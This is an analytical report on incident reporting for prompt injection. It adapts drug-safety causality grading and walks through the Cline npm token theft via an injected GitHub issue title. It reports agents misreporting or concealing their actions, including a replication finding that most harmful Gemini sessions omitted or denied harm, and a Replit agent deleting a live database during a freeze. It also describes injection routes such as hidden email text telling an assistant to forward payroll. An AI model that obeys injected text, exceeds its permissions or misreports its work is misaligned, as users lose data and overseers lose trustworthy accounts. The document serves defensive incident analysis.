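# Designing incident reporting for prompt injection observed in the wild

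## What a report of prompt injection claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker places text in the software's input that makes it follow the attacker instead of its legitimate user or operator. The term dates from 2022, and the attack has mattered more since companies began connecting language models to tools. In an *agent*, the model also chooses actions, such as sending an email, running a command or making a payment, so an attacker who steers the model can steer those actions too.

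In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system, as when a visitor to a shop's website persuades the customer-service bot to break the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text is in content, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, that the system retrieves while working for somebody else. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him. That line is the *injected text*. The recruiter does not see it, and the candidate never has access to the recruiter's system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in content that neither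 the user nor the developer controls.

### Why the boundary fails

Database software has a similar flaw. An attacker enters a command into a web form where the site expects a name, and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this by having the site pass the visitor's entry to the database separately from its own command, so the database can never execute the entry. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved email as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers label each part to mark its source, but the labels are only more input, and the model has to learn in training to follow them.

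*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well language models identify the speaker of a passage, using small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. Which speaker a model took a passage to come from depended more on how the passage sounded than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded about 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion about the speaker, and 70% where they found the most. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. OpenAI wrote in December 2025, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

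None of this means that any particular attack is likely to succeed. The Decoder reported, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the company's model Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The impossibility proof rules out a failure rate of zero, but the rate could still be one in three or one in a million. Someone who finds injected text on a web page therefore learns very little about what any AI system did with it.

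### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose someone writes that an AI assistant leaked a company's files because of prompt injection. That sentence makes five claims, and each can be true while the next is false:

1. The injected text existed in a place where an AI system could read it.
2. A system read it.
3. The system complied, meaning that it did what the injected text asked.
4. The action took effect: the email arrived, the file disappeared, the money moved.
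5. The effect harmed someone.

An invented case shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. Maria manages the office of a small building firm and uses an email assistant that can read her mailbox and forward messages. On Monday morning she asks it to summarise the new mail. On Wednesday she copies a supplier's message into another program and sees a paragraph that had been hidden in white type on a white background. It contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the firm's payroll file to an outside address. She posts a screenshot and writes that the assistant has leaked everybody's salary.

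Her screenshot is good evidence for only the first claim. At this point she has an *attempt*: injected text exists where a system could read it, and nobody knows whether any system followed it. The assistant may have opened only the ten newest messages, or it may have received a version of the email without the white paragraph. Suppose the vendor's log then confirms that the whole message entered the model's input on Monday. That settles the second claim but not the third, because a model may well not follow an instruction in its input.

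Next, Maria finds the payroll file in her Sent folder. If it went to the address in the white paragraph, the assistant almost certainly followed the injected instruction. If it went to the firm's bookkeeper, and an old rule forwards the file to him every month, the date is a coincidence. Even in the first case, the firm's mail gateway may have held back the attachment, so the Sent folder does not prove delivery. A delivered file does harm only if it contains sensitive information, and this one might be a blank template.

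Maria could also ask the assistant what it did, but its answer is poor evidence. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports of agent failures and rebuilt many of them offline. They ignored the agents' own accounts when deciding whether harm had occurred, and used software to check files, outgoing emails and network logs. In several of the original events, the agent had misreported its actions.

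The inference also fails in the other direction. If Maria had started from the harm, with the firm's salaries circulating at a competitor, she would not have known the cause. A stolen password or a careless colleague would explain it equally well. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 recorded events with the most detailed source they could find for each, they had to correct 76 of the records, usually for a number, a date or the name of a model. Two more records conflicted with their sources. In one of those, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

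A screenshot of the injected text doesn't show what the user had asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical document with a sentence that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary, an agent that sends the report has acted on an instruction the user didn't authorize. If the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, sending the report is part of the task. Maria's request for a summary is therefore part of the evidence, and an account that omits it leaves open whether an attack took place.

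### Incident, near miss, demonstration, vulnerability

If an outsider received and read the payroll file, Maria's firm has had an *incident*, which is compliance in real use that harmed someone who had not agreed to a test. If the gateway stopped the file, the event is a *near miss*. That term also covers an attempt that reached a system in real use but got no further, for instance because the model ignored it. A *demonstration* is a researcher's successful attack on a shipped product with no real victim, such as sending the same email to her own test account and watching the assistant forward a dummy file. The *vulnerability* is the weakness in the product that makes all of these possible. It exists before anyone exploits it, so a vulnerability record describes a product and need not describe an event.

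Published collections often put demonstrations and harmful incidents under one heading, which can greatly affect a count. Wang and colleagues use "incident" broadly enough to include demonstrations, but they also sorted their 199 eligible cases by type of evidence. Of the 89 demonstrations by researchers, 76 were prompt injection, compared with only 2 of the 72 cases that had caused harm in the wild. Pooling the two groups would give 78 cases of prompt injection, 76 of which had no victim. The collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and published, so it doesn't show that harmful prompt injection is rare, but the number of demonstrations isn't evidence that it is common either.

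Demonstrations also tend to give the attacker advantages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, whose organisers worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Contestants knew more about an agent's conversation and tools than a real attacker usually would. The organisers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability rather than a measure of how often attacks happen.

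The standard definitions of an incident also disagree about near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires harm that has occurred, as does the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. If the gateway held Maria's file, her case would meet only the database's definition.

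### What drug safety offers

Drug regulators have worked with accounts like Maria's for decades. Companies test a medicine before it goes on sale, but some harms appear only when millions of people take it. A patient, relative, doctor or pharmacist who notices something may send a *spontaneous report*, a voluntary account of an event outside any planned study. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes using these reports to develop hypotheses about possible harms.

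A few reports can be enough. The agency received four reports of a serious bone-marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox in 2000, and a revised label followed. One report was enough for a product that surgeons use to stop bleeding. A patient became paralysed after rib surgery, and it turned out that the product could swell and press on the spinal cord. A few reports are useful evidence when the event is very rare, unexpected and happens soon after treatment. Strokes and heart attacks are harder to attribute to a drug because they also happen to people who never took it.

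The same reasoning applies to Maria's assistant. If it sends a payroll file to an address that appears only in a hidden paragraph, there are few explanations other than prompt injection, so a single well-documented case would justify an investigation. A misleading summary is weaker evidence, because language models also write misleading summaries when no attacker is present.

Such reports cannot establish how often an event occurs. The FDA warns users of its database about this, and also that the database contains duplicates and that submission of a report does not mean anyone has confirmed the information in it. The number of reports depends on how many people took the drug and what share of those affected reported it, as well as on how dangerous the drug is. Underreporting lowers the count, and publicity can raise it without any additional events. A database can yield a *signal*, which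 is a pattern that deserves investigation. The FDA publishes a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, with an explicit warning that a drug's appearance there means the agency is evaluating a possible risk and has not concluded that the drug has it.

Drug regulators also use separate terms for sequence and cause. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international guideline in effect in the EU since March 2026, defines an *adverse event* as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who received a medicine, whatever the cause. An *adverse reaction* is one for which a causal link to the medicine is at least a reasonable possibility. The claim that the payroll file left Maria's mailbox after the assistant read the email corresponds to an adverse event, while the claim that it left because of the email corresponds to an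 adverse reaction. The guideline also covers near misses, in the form of medication errors that never reached a patient. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted surveillance of near misses for AI.

Borrowing from this system already has official backing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, made adverse event reporting one of its eight principles, on the ground that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm. The parts of this system have rough counterparts in prompt injection.

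| Drug safety | Prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Drug | Product and model version |
| Patient | Deployment: one installation, with its permissions, connected accounts and safeguards |
| Adverse event | Compliance, or the harm that followed |
| Doses taken | Exposure: occasions on which the event could have happened, such as agent sessions that read untrusted content |

A report that names only the model leaves out conditions that can greatly change an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

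### Where the comparison strains

Attackers can read a published warning and try something else, whereas a drug's side effects do not change because a regulator has warned about them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, more than simple commands to override instructions. Reports about last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. Analysts also cannot assume that reports are independent of one another. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack through failed attempts, so ten near misses in a week could come from ten attackers or from one. A detailed public report may also teach the method to others, a risk that does not arise when describing a drug's side effects.

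The products also change, often without notice. A tablet sold under one name has the same composition from month to month, and its packet carries a batch number, but a vendor can alter a hosted AI product overnight without changing its name. Vendors have good reason to make such changes. OpenAI, for example, runs what it calls a rapid response loop for its Atlas browser, in which it searches for new attacks and ships mitigations quickly. But if Maria's vendor updates the assistant on Tuesday, an investigator who tries the email on Thursday is testing a different product. If nothing happens, that doesn't refute her report, because the update may have fixed the problem.

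The most serious problem is that the harm may leave no visible sign. Spontaneous reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm, as a patient notices a rash. In the public competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer to the user. Chang and colleagues describe injected text that stays in an agent's memory and acts in a later session, when the user has no reason to connect the result with a document read earlier. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that web scans find most injected text in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Human reporters are valuable for ordinary failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But when an attack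 is concealed, those people may see what looks like a normal email summary. The cases that users do report will probably over-represent clumsy attacks that left something odd on the screen.

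## Single case reports and how to judge them

Drug regulators decide whether to accept a report before they decide what caused the event, and they require little for acceptance. Under EMA's guideline, a report needs four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect drug and at least one adverse event. The reporter does not have to show that the drug caused the event. Under the guideline, an unprompted report implies that the reporter suspects a link.

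"Identifiable" means there is enough information to show that a real person exists. A patient's age or initials will do, and a reporter may withhold her name. A username alone is not enough, and a second-hand account counts as incomplete. A statement that twenty patients fell ill counts as no cases until somebody can connect the illness to a specific patient.

In prompt injection, the deployment corresponds to the patient, and the event is compliance with the injected text or the harm that followed. The reporter is a person who saw the event or its traces and can answer questions about them. The suspect drug is harder to translate because both the product and the injected text are suspects. When two drugs may have interacted, the guideline counts both as suspects. Injected text has no effect until a product reads it, so a report should name both.

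The guideline drops the requirement for a patient in reports of near misses. A similar exception would let a registry accept an attempted injection, such as injected text on a web page, even when nobody knows of a deployment that read it.

Maria's account of the payroll file passes this test, but passing establishes only that there is something to investigate. Under the guideline, companies should also keep the reporter's own words and record their evaluation separately. Her claim that the assistant leaked everybody's salary would stay on file as she made it, next to an assessor's judgement that she had so far documented only an attempt.

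### Grading the cause

The usual vocabulary for that judgement comes from Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*. The centre developed it with the national agencies in an international drug-monitoring programme. It has six categories:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no other drug or disease explains the event, the patient's response to stopping the drug fits, and the event is specific enough to point to the drug.
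- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, another cause is unlikely, and the response to stopping is reasonable.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but something else could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor needs more data or is still examining it.
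- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it.

*Dechallenge* means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction fades, and *rechallenge* means giving it again to see whether the reaction returns. Doctors can rarely justify a rechallenge, since it may hurt the patient, and most reports are graded possible or probable. The centre acknowledges that grading cannot prove a connection or accurately measure its likelihood.

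The Naranjo scale replaces the overall judgement with points. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to grade 63 published cases. Using only verbal definitions, pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of cases. Six weeks later they graded the same cases with the scale and agreed on 83% to 92%.

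LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, gives the points for each answer. "Do not know" always scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No | Counterpart in prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | Earlier cases with this product and kind of attack |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the action follow the reading of the injected text? |
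| 3. Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | Did the behaviour stop once somebody removed the text? |
| 4. Did it return when the drug did? | +2 | −1 | Does the same text produce the action again? |
| 5. Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | User's request, ordinary model error, stolen password, old mail rule |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does the action occur without the injected text? |
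| 7. Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 | Does a log show the text in the model's input? |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | No good counterpart |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly before? | +1 | 0 | Has this deployment complied before? |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Sent mail, network records, changed files |

A total of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

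Most of the questions carry over, but their weights don't fit well. Suppose Maria's payroll file went to an address that appeared only in the hidden paragraph, and the vendor's log shows that paragraph in the model's input. The case scores 1 for earlier reports of such attacks, 2 for timing, 2 for the absence of another cause, 1 for the log and 1 for the sent message. The total of 7 makes it only "probable", although such an address leaves few other explanations. The WHO-UMC system handles this better because it allows "certain" without a rechallenge if the event is distinctive enough, as when a patient goes into anaphylactic shock after a drug he has had before. An address found only in the hidden paragraph is distinctive in the same way.

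Dechallenge is of little use when the harm is a single action. The assistant sent the file once, and removing the email afterwards changes nothing. Dechallenge is more useful when injected text has been saved in an agent's memory and keeps affecting its behaviour, because an investigator can delete the entry and see whether the behaviour stops.

Rechallenge is much easier than in medicine, because an investigator can give the text to a copy of the system with dummy files. But a failed repeat means less, because models do not respond identically every time and the vendor may have changed the product. If an attack works on 5% of runs, twenty runs will all fail 36% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The Naranjo scale deducts a point for one failed rechallenge, which would be a mistake here. A successful repeat shows that the text can cause the action,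 but the original action may still have had another cause. Wang and colleagues go further by rebuilding the incident with a matched control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause.

Question 5, on other causes, gave Naranjo and colleagues' raters the most trouble, and later studies found less agreement overall. LiverTox cites two reviewers who applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on 45% of them. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 37 published cases with a newer tool. Their kappa was 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a language model does not remove the difficulty. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a small medical model matched human assessors more than 80% of the time on six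 of the ten Naranjo questions, but only 53% to 64% of the time on timing, other causes and objective evidence. A prompt injection case depends mostly on those three questions, so a registry should publish the answer to each question along with the grade.

### The unauthorised Cline package

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. Developers can install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February 2026, an intruder published version 2.3.0 there. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the program itself was identical to the previous release, but the intruder had added an installation step that put OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m.

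This part of the case is well documented. Anyone who downloaded the package could read the file containing the added step. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account, rather than the project's automated pipeline, had published the release, and it lacked the usual cryptographic proof of origin. The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from Likhith.

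The number of downloads can exceed the number of affected machines, because one build server can download a package many times and a security scanner can download it without running it. Likhith wrote only that affected machines "may have had" OpenClaw installed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the step evidently ran on some machines.

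Security firms also disagreed about how much an installation mattered. Likhith described OpenClaw as a back door that survives a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs said the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service, and considered the overall impact low. Cline found no evidence that the intruder had accessed user data.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts every download as a machine and every machine as compromised. It also contradicts itself in a single sentence, saying that the release was live for eight hours before StepSecurity flagged it and that StepSecurity flagged it after 14 minutes. Under the drug-safety rule about unnamed patients, none of the 4,000 downloads would count as a case until somebody identified an affected installation.

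### How the intruder got the token

The headline also includes a cause, which involves prompt injection. The intruder published the release using a valid npm token, which lets its holder upload packages in Cline's name. Cline had exposed that token through an AI agent.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to answer new issues on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. An issue is a public bug report or request, and anyone with an account can open one. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. The agent had no access to the token, but the job that published Cline's nightly releases did, and the two shared a cache of files. An attacker could write an issue title that made the agent run a program to replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and expose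 the token.

The security researcher Adnan Khan published this route in *Clinejection* (2026) on 9 February, after more than five weeks of private messages had failed to get the problem fixed. He had tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, where the agent ran his program in every attempt. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of his post and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 11 February it told Khan that it had revoked every earlier token, but one still worked, and the intruder used it six days later.

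Two public records of the case are much shorter. The security advisory, which appears in a database of open-source vulnerabilities as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers the release and rates its severity low. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* covers the whole chain but qualifies the disputed part with "reportedly". The four accounts compare as follows:

| Link in the chain | Cline | Khan | Advisory (OSV) | AI Incident Database |
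|---|---|---|---|---|
| An issue title could steer the agent | Confirms it | Showed it on a mirror | No mention | "Reportedly" |
| Somebody sent injected text to the real agent | Writes that an attacker "could" | Calls it the most obvious path | No mention | "Reportedly" |
| Altered files reached the nightly job | Writes that an attacker "could"; credits Khan with spotting warning signs | Infers it from failed jobs, 31 January to 3 February | No mention | "Reportedly" |
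| Somebody stole the token | Calls the token exposed; shows no log of a theft | Received an anonymous email from a person claiming to have it | Calls the token compromised; gives no route | "Reportedly" |
| The intruder published 2.3.0 with the token | Fact | Fact | Fact | Fact |
| The release installed OpenClaw for users | Fact; no count | Describes the added step | Fact; no count | Fact; no count |

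None of the four reports gives the text that reached the real agent. Michael Bargury found it in GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation opened issue 8904 at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The issue's title told the agent to install a package from the account's copy of the repository. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since disappeared, so an investigator could not have recovered the text without the archive.

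This is good evidence that someone targeted the real agent, but not yet that the agent complied, because nobody has published the log of what it did with issue 8904. Bargury recovered the package's install script, which fetched a second program, but the attacker had deleted that program. He writes that he could not recover it, although his list of technical traces marks one copy as recovered.

### Did the attacker copy the researcher?

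Khan published his findings twelve days after issue 8904, so the attacker cannot have learned the method from his post. The mirror is a more likely source. Khan confirmed to Bargury that it had been public "until recently", and from 2 January it contained his test issues with their injected text. The title of issue 8904 pointed the agent to a particular version of the code in the same way as Khan's tests. It also used the same made-up package name, which two people are unlikely to have invented independently.

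Copying from Khan's proof of concept is by far the best explanation for the attacker's title. Bargury's first write-up, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, called the title "exactly the payload" in that proof of concept, which is probably a slight overstatement because the attacker's title pointed to the attacker's own code. In a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies testing on Cline's repository and attributes the release to an unknown actor. The evidence fits his account, but it also means that his public test issues probably helped the attacker while Khan was trying to have the flaw fixed privately.

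### What grade the case deserves

The case contains two causal claims that should get different grades. The claim that version 2.3.0 caused OpenClaw to be installed is certain in the WHO-UMC sense, because the package contains the instruction to install it. The claim that injected text in an issue title led to the token being stolen is less certain.

 

The timing supports a grade of "probable" for the theft. The attempt came on 28 January, and the nightly jobs failed suspiciously from 31 January to 3 February. On 10 February, Khan's anonymous correspondent wrote that Cline's npm credentials still worked. By then anyone could have read Khan's post and made up a theft, but the correspondent was right that the credentials still worked, while Cline believed they did not.

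Other explanations remain. The agent was open to every GitHub user for seven weeks, so a different person could have taken the token by the same route. The token could also have leaked in an unrelated way, such as from a maintainer's computer. And the account behind issue 8904 may not belong to whoever published the package twenty days later. Bargury attributes both to one actor with "HIGH" confidence, while Khan qualifies the link with "presumably".

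Dechallenge (removing the suspected cause to see whether the harm stops) doesn't help here. The harm came after Cline removed the agent on 9 February, but a stolen token keeps working after the vulnerability is closed. Khan's test on the mirror is a partial rechallenge (reintroducing the cause to see whether the harm recurs), because it covered only the first step.

The Naranjo scale gives a lower grade. The theft claim gets 2 points for timing, 1 for objective evidence of the unauthorised release and perhaps 1 for earlier reports of similar attacks. If the other answers are "do not know", the total is 3 or 4, which the scale grades as "possible". An assessor who felt able to rule out other causes would add 2 points, raising the grade to "probable". The grade therefore depends on question 5, which asks about other causes and on which Naranjo and colleagues' raters disagreed most.

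Several retellings leave out this uncertainty. The Hacker News describes Khan's route and adds that "this is exactly what happened". Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) carefully separates what happened from what could have happened, but its opening still describes the intruder as exploiting "the same flaw". Of the five reports in the AI Incident Database, two come from Cline, one from Khan, and two from security firms that examined the package, so they are not five independent accounts.

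### The evidence that decides a case

The log of the agent's run on issue 8904 would settle much of this, because it should show whether the title entered the prompt and which commands the agent then ran. Cline and GitHub are most likely to have it. Judging most cases requires a similar set of records, and the person who notices the event rarely has more than one or two of them.

| Evidence | Usual holder |
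|---|---|
| Injected text exactly as the system read it, and where it was | User, owner of the page or mailbox, public archives |
| Full context: the developer's instructions, the user's request, other retrieved content | Deployer (the organisation running the agent) or vendor |
| Tool-call log: each tool, its inputs, the order of calls and the identity used | Deployer; each tool's provider for its own part |
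| Product and model version, with recent changes | Vendor |
| Permissions and safeguards at the time | Deployer |
| Timestamps, with time zone | Everyone who keeps a log |

The details of the tool calls matter because different failures can end in the same harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)* lists a faulty tool, the wrong tool, wrong inputs and a bad sequence of calls as separate causes. It also recommends reporting the identity behind each call, which helps an investigator tell whether the agent got around an access control or had more access than it needed. Time zones matter too, because issue 8904 dates from 27 January in New York and 28 January in UTC, and Bargury uses both.

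*Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* proposes that developers and deployers either include relevant records in an incident report or keep them for investigators to request. Some of these records are sensitive, including users' prompts and the documentation of proprietary models. *Visibility into AI Agents (2024)* points out that tool providers can keep logs too. A deployer's log better shows how a tool affected the agent, while a provider's log better shows what the tool did. The provider's log can also help check the account of a deployer that has reason to play down an incident.

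The records often do not exist. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, note that developers may not foresee which function calls will matter, or may turn off complete logging because of its cost and privacy risks. They describe a case where a research agent produced a false answer. The analyst had three possible explanations: the model made an error, somebody had manipulated the web pages, or somebody had planted false material in the agent's knowledge base. A log of the agent's broad steps was enough to identify the knowledge base as the source, but it did not show which function call had brought in the bad material, and 1,518 candidates remained in the code. A log can thus be detailed enough to grade the cause of a case but too coarse to help find the poisoned file.

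The agent's own explanation cannot fill these gaps. A language model asked why it sent a file will write a plausible answer whether or not it has a record of sending it. If the injected text is still in its context, that text can also shape the answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models succeeded and left no sign in the agent's final answer. An agent's statement can suggest where to look, but an investigator should give it no points under question 10.

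AI tools that investigate incidents need the same checks. Bargury used one called Raptor, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, and it identified a suspect account and issue 8904 within five minutes. Those findings were valuable because other people could check them against GH Archive. The archive could not show who was behind two other accounts that had been testing the same attack, so Khan had to tell Bargury that they were his.

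## Controlled replication of reported incidents

When the original log is missing, an investigator can still rebuild the situation and run an agent in it. Wang and colleagues do this with ROGUE-AI, a system that runs agents repeatedly in both the rebuilt incident and a matched control.

### Turning a report into an experiment

The first step in replicating an incident is to rewrite the report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and a harm. The running example comes from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. In the rebuilt version, the task is to fix a bug in a demo application, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is a test suite that uses the same database as the live site. The action is running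 the tests, and the harm is the loss of the live records.

Maria's report fits the same form. Her task was to summarize the new mail, and the environment was a mailbox with an assistant that could forward messages. The hazard was the hidden paragraph, the action was forwarding the payroll file, and the harm was that the file reached the outside address.

A report of this kind implies that the harm is more likely with the hazard than without it. For a model M, the size of the effect is

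τ_M = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

where h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. If Maria's assistant sent the file in 30% of runs with the hidden paragraph and 2% without it, the effect would be 28 percentage points. If it sent the file in 30% of runs either way, she would be wrong about the cause, however often the harm recurred.

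AI agents do most of the work of building each replication. One agent links each part of the claim to a sentence in the report, and another writes an offline copy with synthetic data. A model from a different vendor reviews the result and can send it back for repair up to three times. In a prompt injection case, the matched control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length, so the tested agent still has an email to read. The whole process, including runs on five models, cost $3.28 per replication.

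A rebuilt incident has to meet five conditions before it can test the claim:

| Condition | Requirement | How Maria's case could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some course of action causes the harm in the incident copy | The rebuilt assistant cannot send attachments |
| Harm needs the hazard | No course of action causes the harm in the control | An old mail rule sends the file in both copies |
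| Minimal difference | The copies differ only in the hazard | The control also has a stricter system prompt |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no more inducement than the report describes | The assistant would have to open an old email that has nothing to do with the request |
| Fidelity to the report | Each element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The builder adds a line telling the assistant to obey its emails |

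If the hazard is reachable, the harm cannot occur without it, and the copies differ in nothing else, then the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt incident. Whether that estimate also applies to the original incident depends on whether the path to the hazard is natural and how closely the rebuilt incident matches the report. Some of these checks are easy to automate. A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the incident copy and in no control, and a script that acts carefully must never cause it. Software can also compare the files, tools and prompts of the two copies.

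### Scoring the runs

Software evaluated each run by the final state of the environment, not by the agent's account of what it did. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, its last message omitted or denied the harm.

Wang and colleagues tested five models, usually running each three times per condition, for 15 incident sessions per replication. They compared these with the control sessions using Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of harmful sessions, the test calculates how often chance alone would put at least as many in the incident condition as were observed there. For example, if 7 of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions caused harm, chance would produce that split about 0.3% of the time.

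Three incident sessions and three control sessions are too few to show a statistically significant difference for a single model. Even if all three incident sessions caused harm and no control session did, the probability of that result arising by chance would be 1 in 20, which just misses the usual requirement of less than 0.05. Pooling the five models gives enough sessions, but the result then applies to the mixture of models rather than to any one of them.

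With 100 replications and no real effects, about five could pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by ranking the probabilities from smallest to largest and giving each rank its own threshold. With 100 tests, the thresholds are 0.0005 for the smallest, 0.001 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest probability that meets its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller probability. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false.

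A replication is "supported" if it passes the corrected test. It is "suggestive" if it fails that test but at least one incident session caused harm, and "not reproduced" if no incident session caused harm.

### What the replications found

The study covered 108 replications of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. This difference is strong evidence that the hazards, rather than the tasks, caused most of the harm. The results of individual replications were more mixed. Of these, 32 were supported, 23 were suggestive and 51 did not reproduce. In the other two, agents caused harm but there was no control.

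ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. That figure includes 39 of the 51 initial failures, which worked after further attempts, some on older models. It also counts the harm as reproduced if even one session caused it. Only 30% of the replications were supported in the main runs, which is the better measure of how many reports passed a controlled test at the first attempt.

The results were stable when the team ran GPT-5.6-luna another 30 times on each of 15 replications, using the same builds. Harm occurred in the same replications as before and in no others, and the controls caused none in 600 sessions. Results were less consistent when a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated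 in only 6 of the 11 cases. Running one build many times can therefore make the verdict on a single report look more certain than it is.

### Prompt injection, model by model

The models differed most in their response to prompt injection. The table gives the share of incident sessions that caused harm. In the matching controls, that share was never above 1%.

| Type of replication | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
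|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 43 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 22% | 28% |
| Malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 62% | 49% | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 20% | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| All replications | 108 | 19% | 18% | 25% | 31% | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 prompt injection sessions. Replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection on all five models, as Wang and colleagues emphasise. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the gap is one percentage point.

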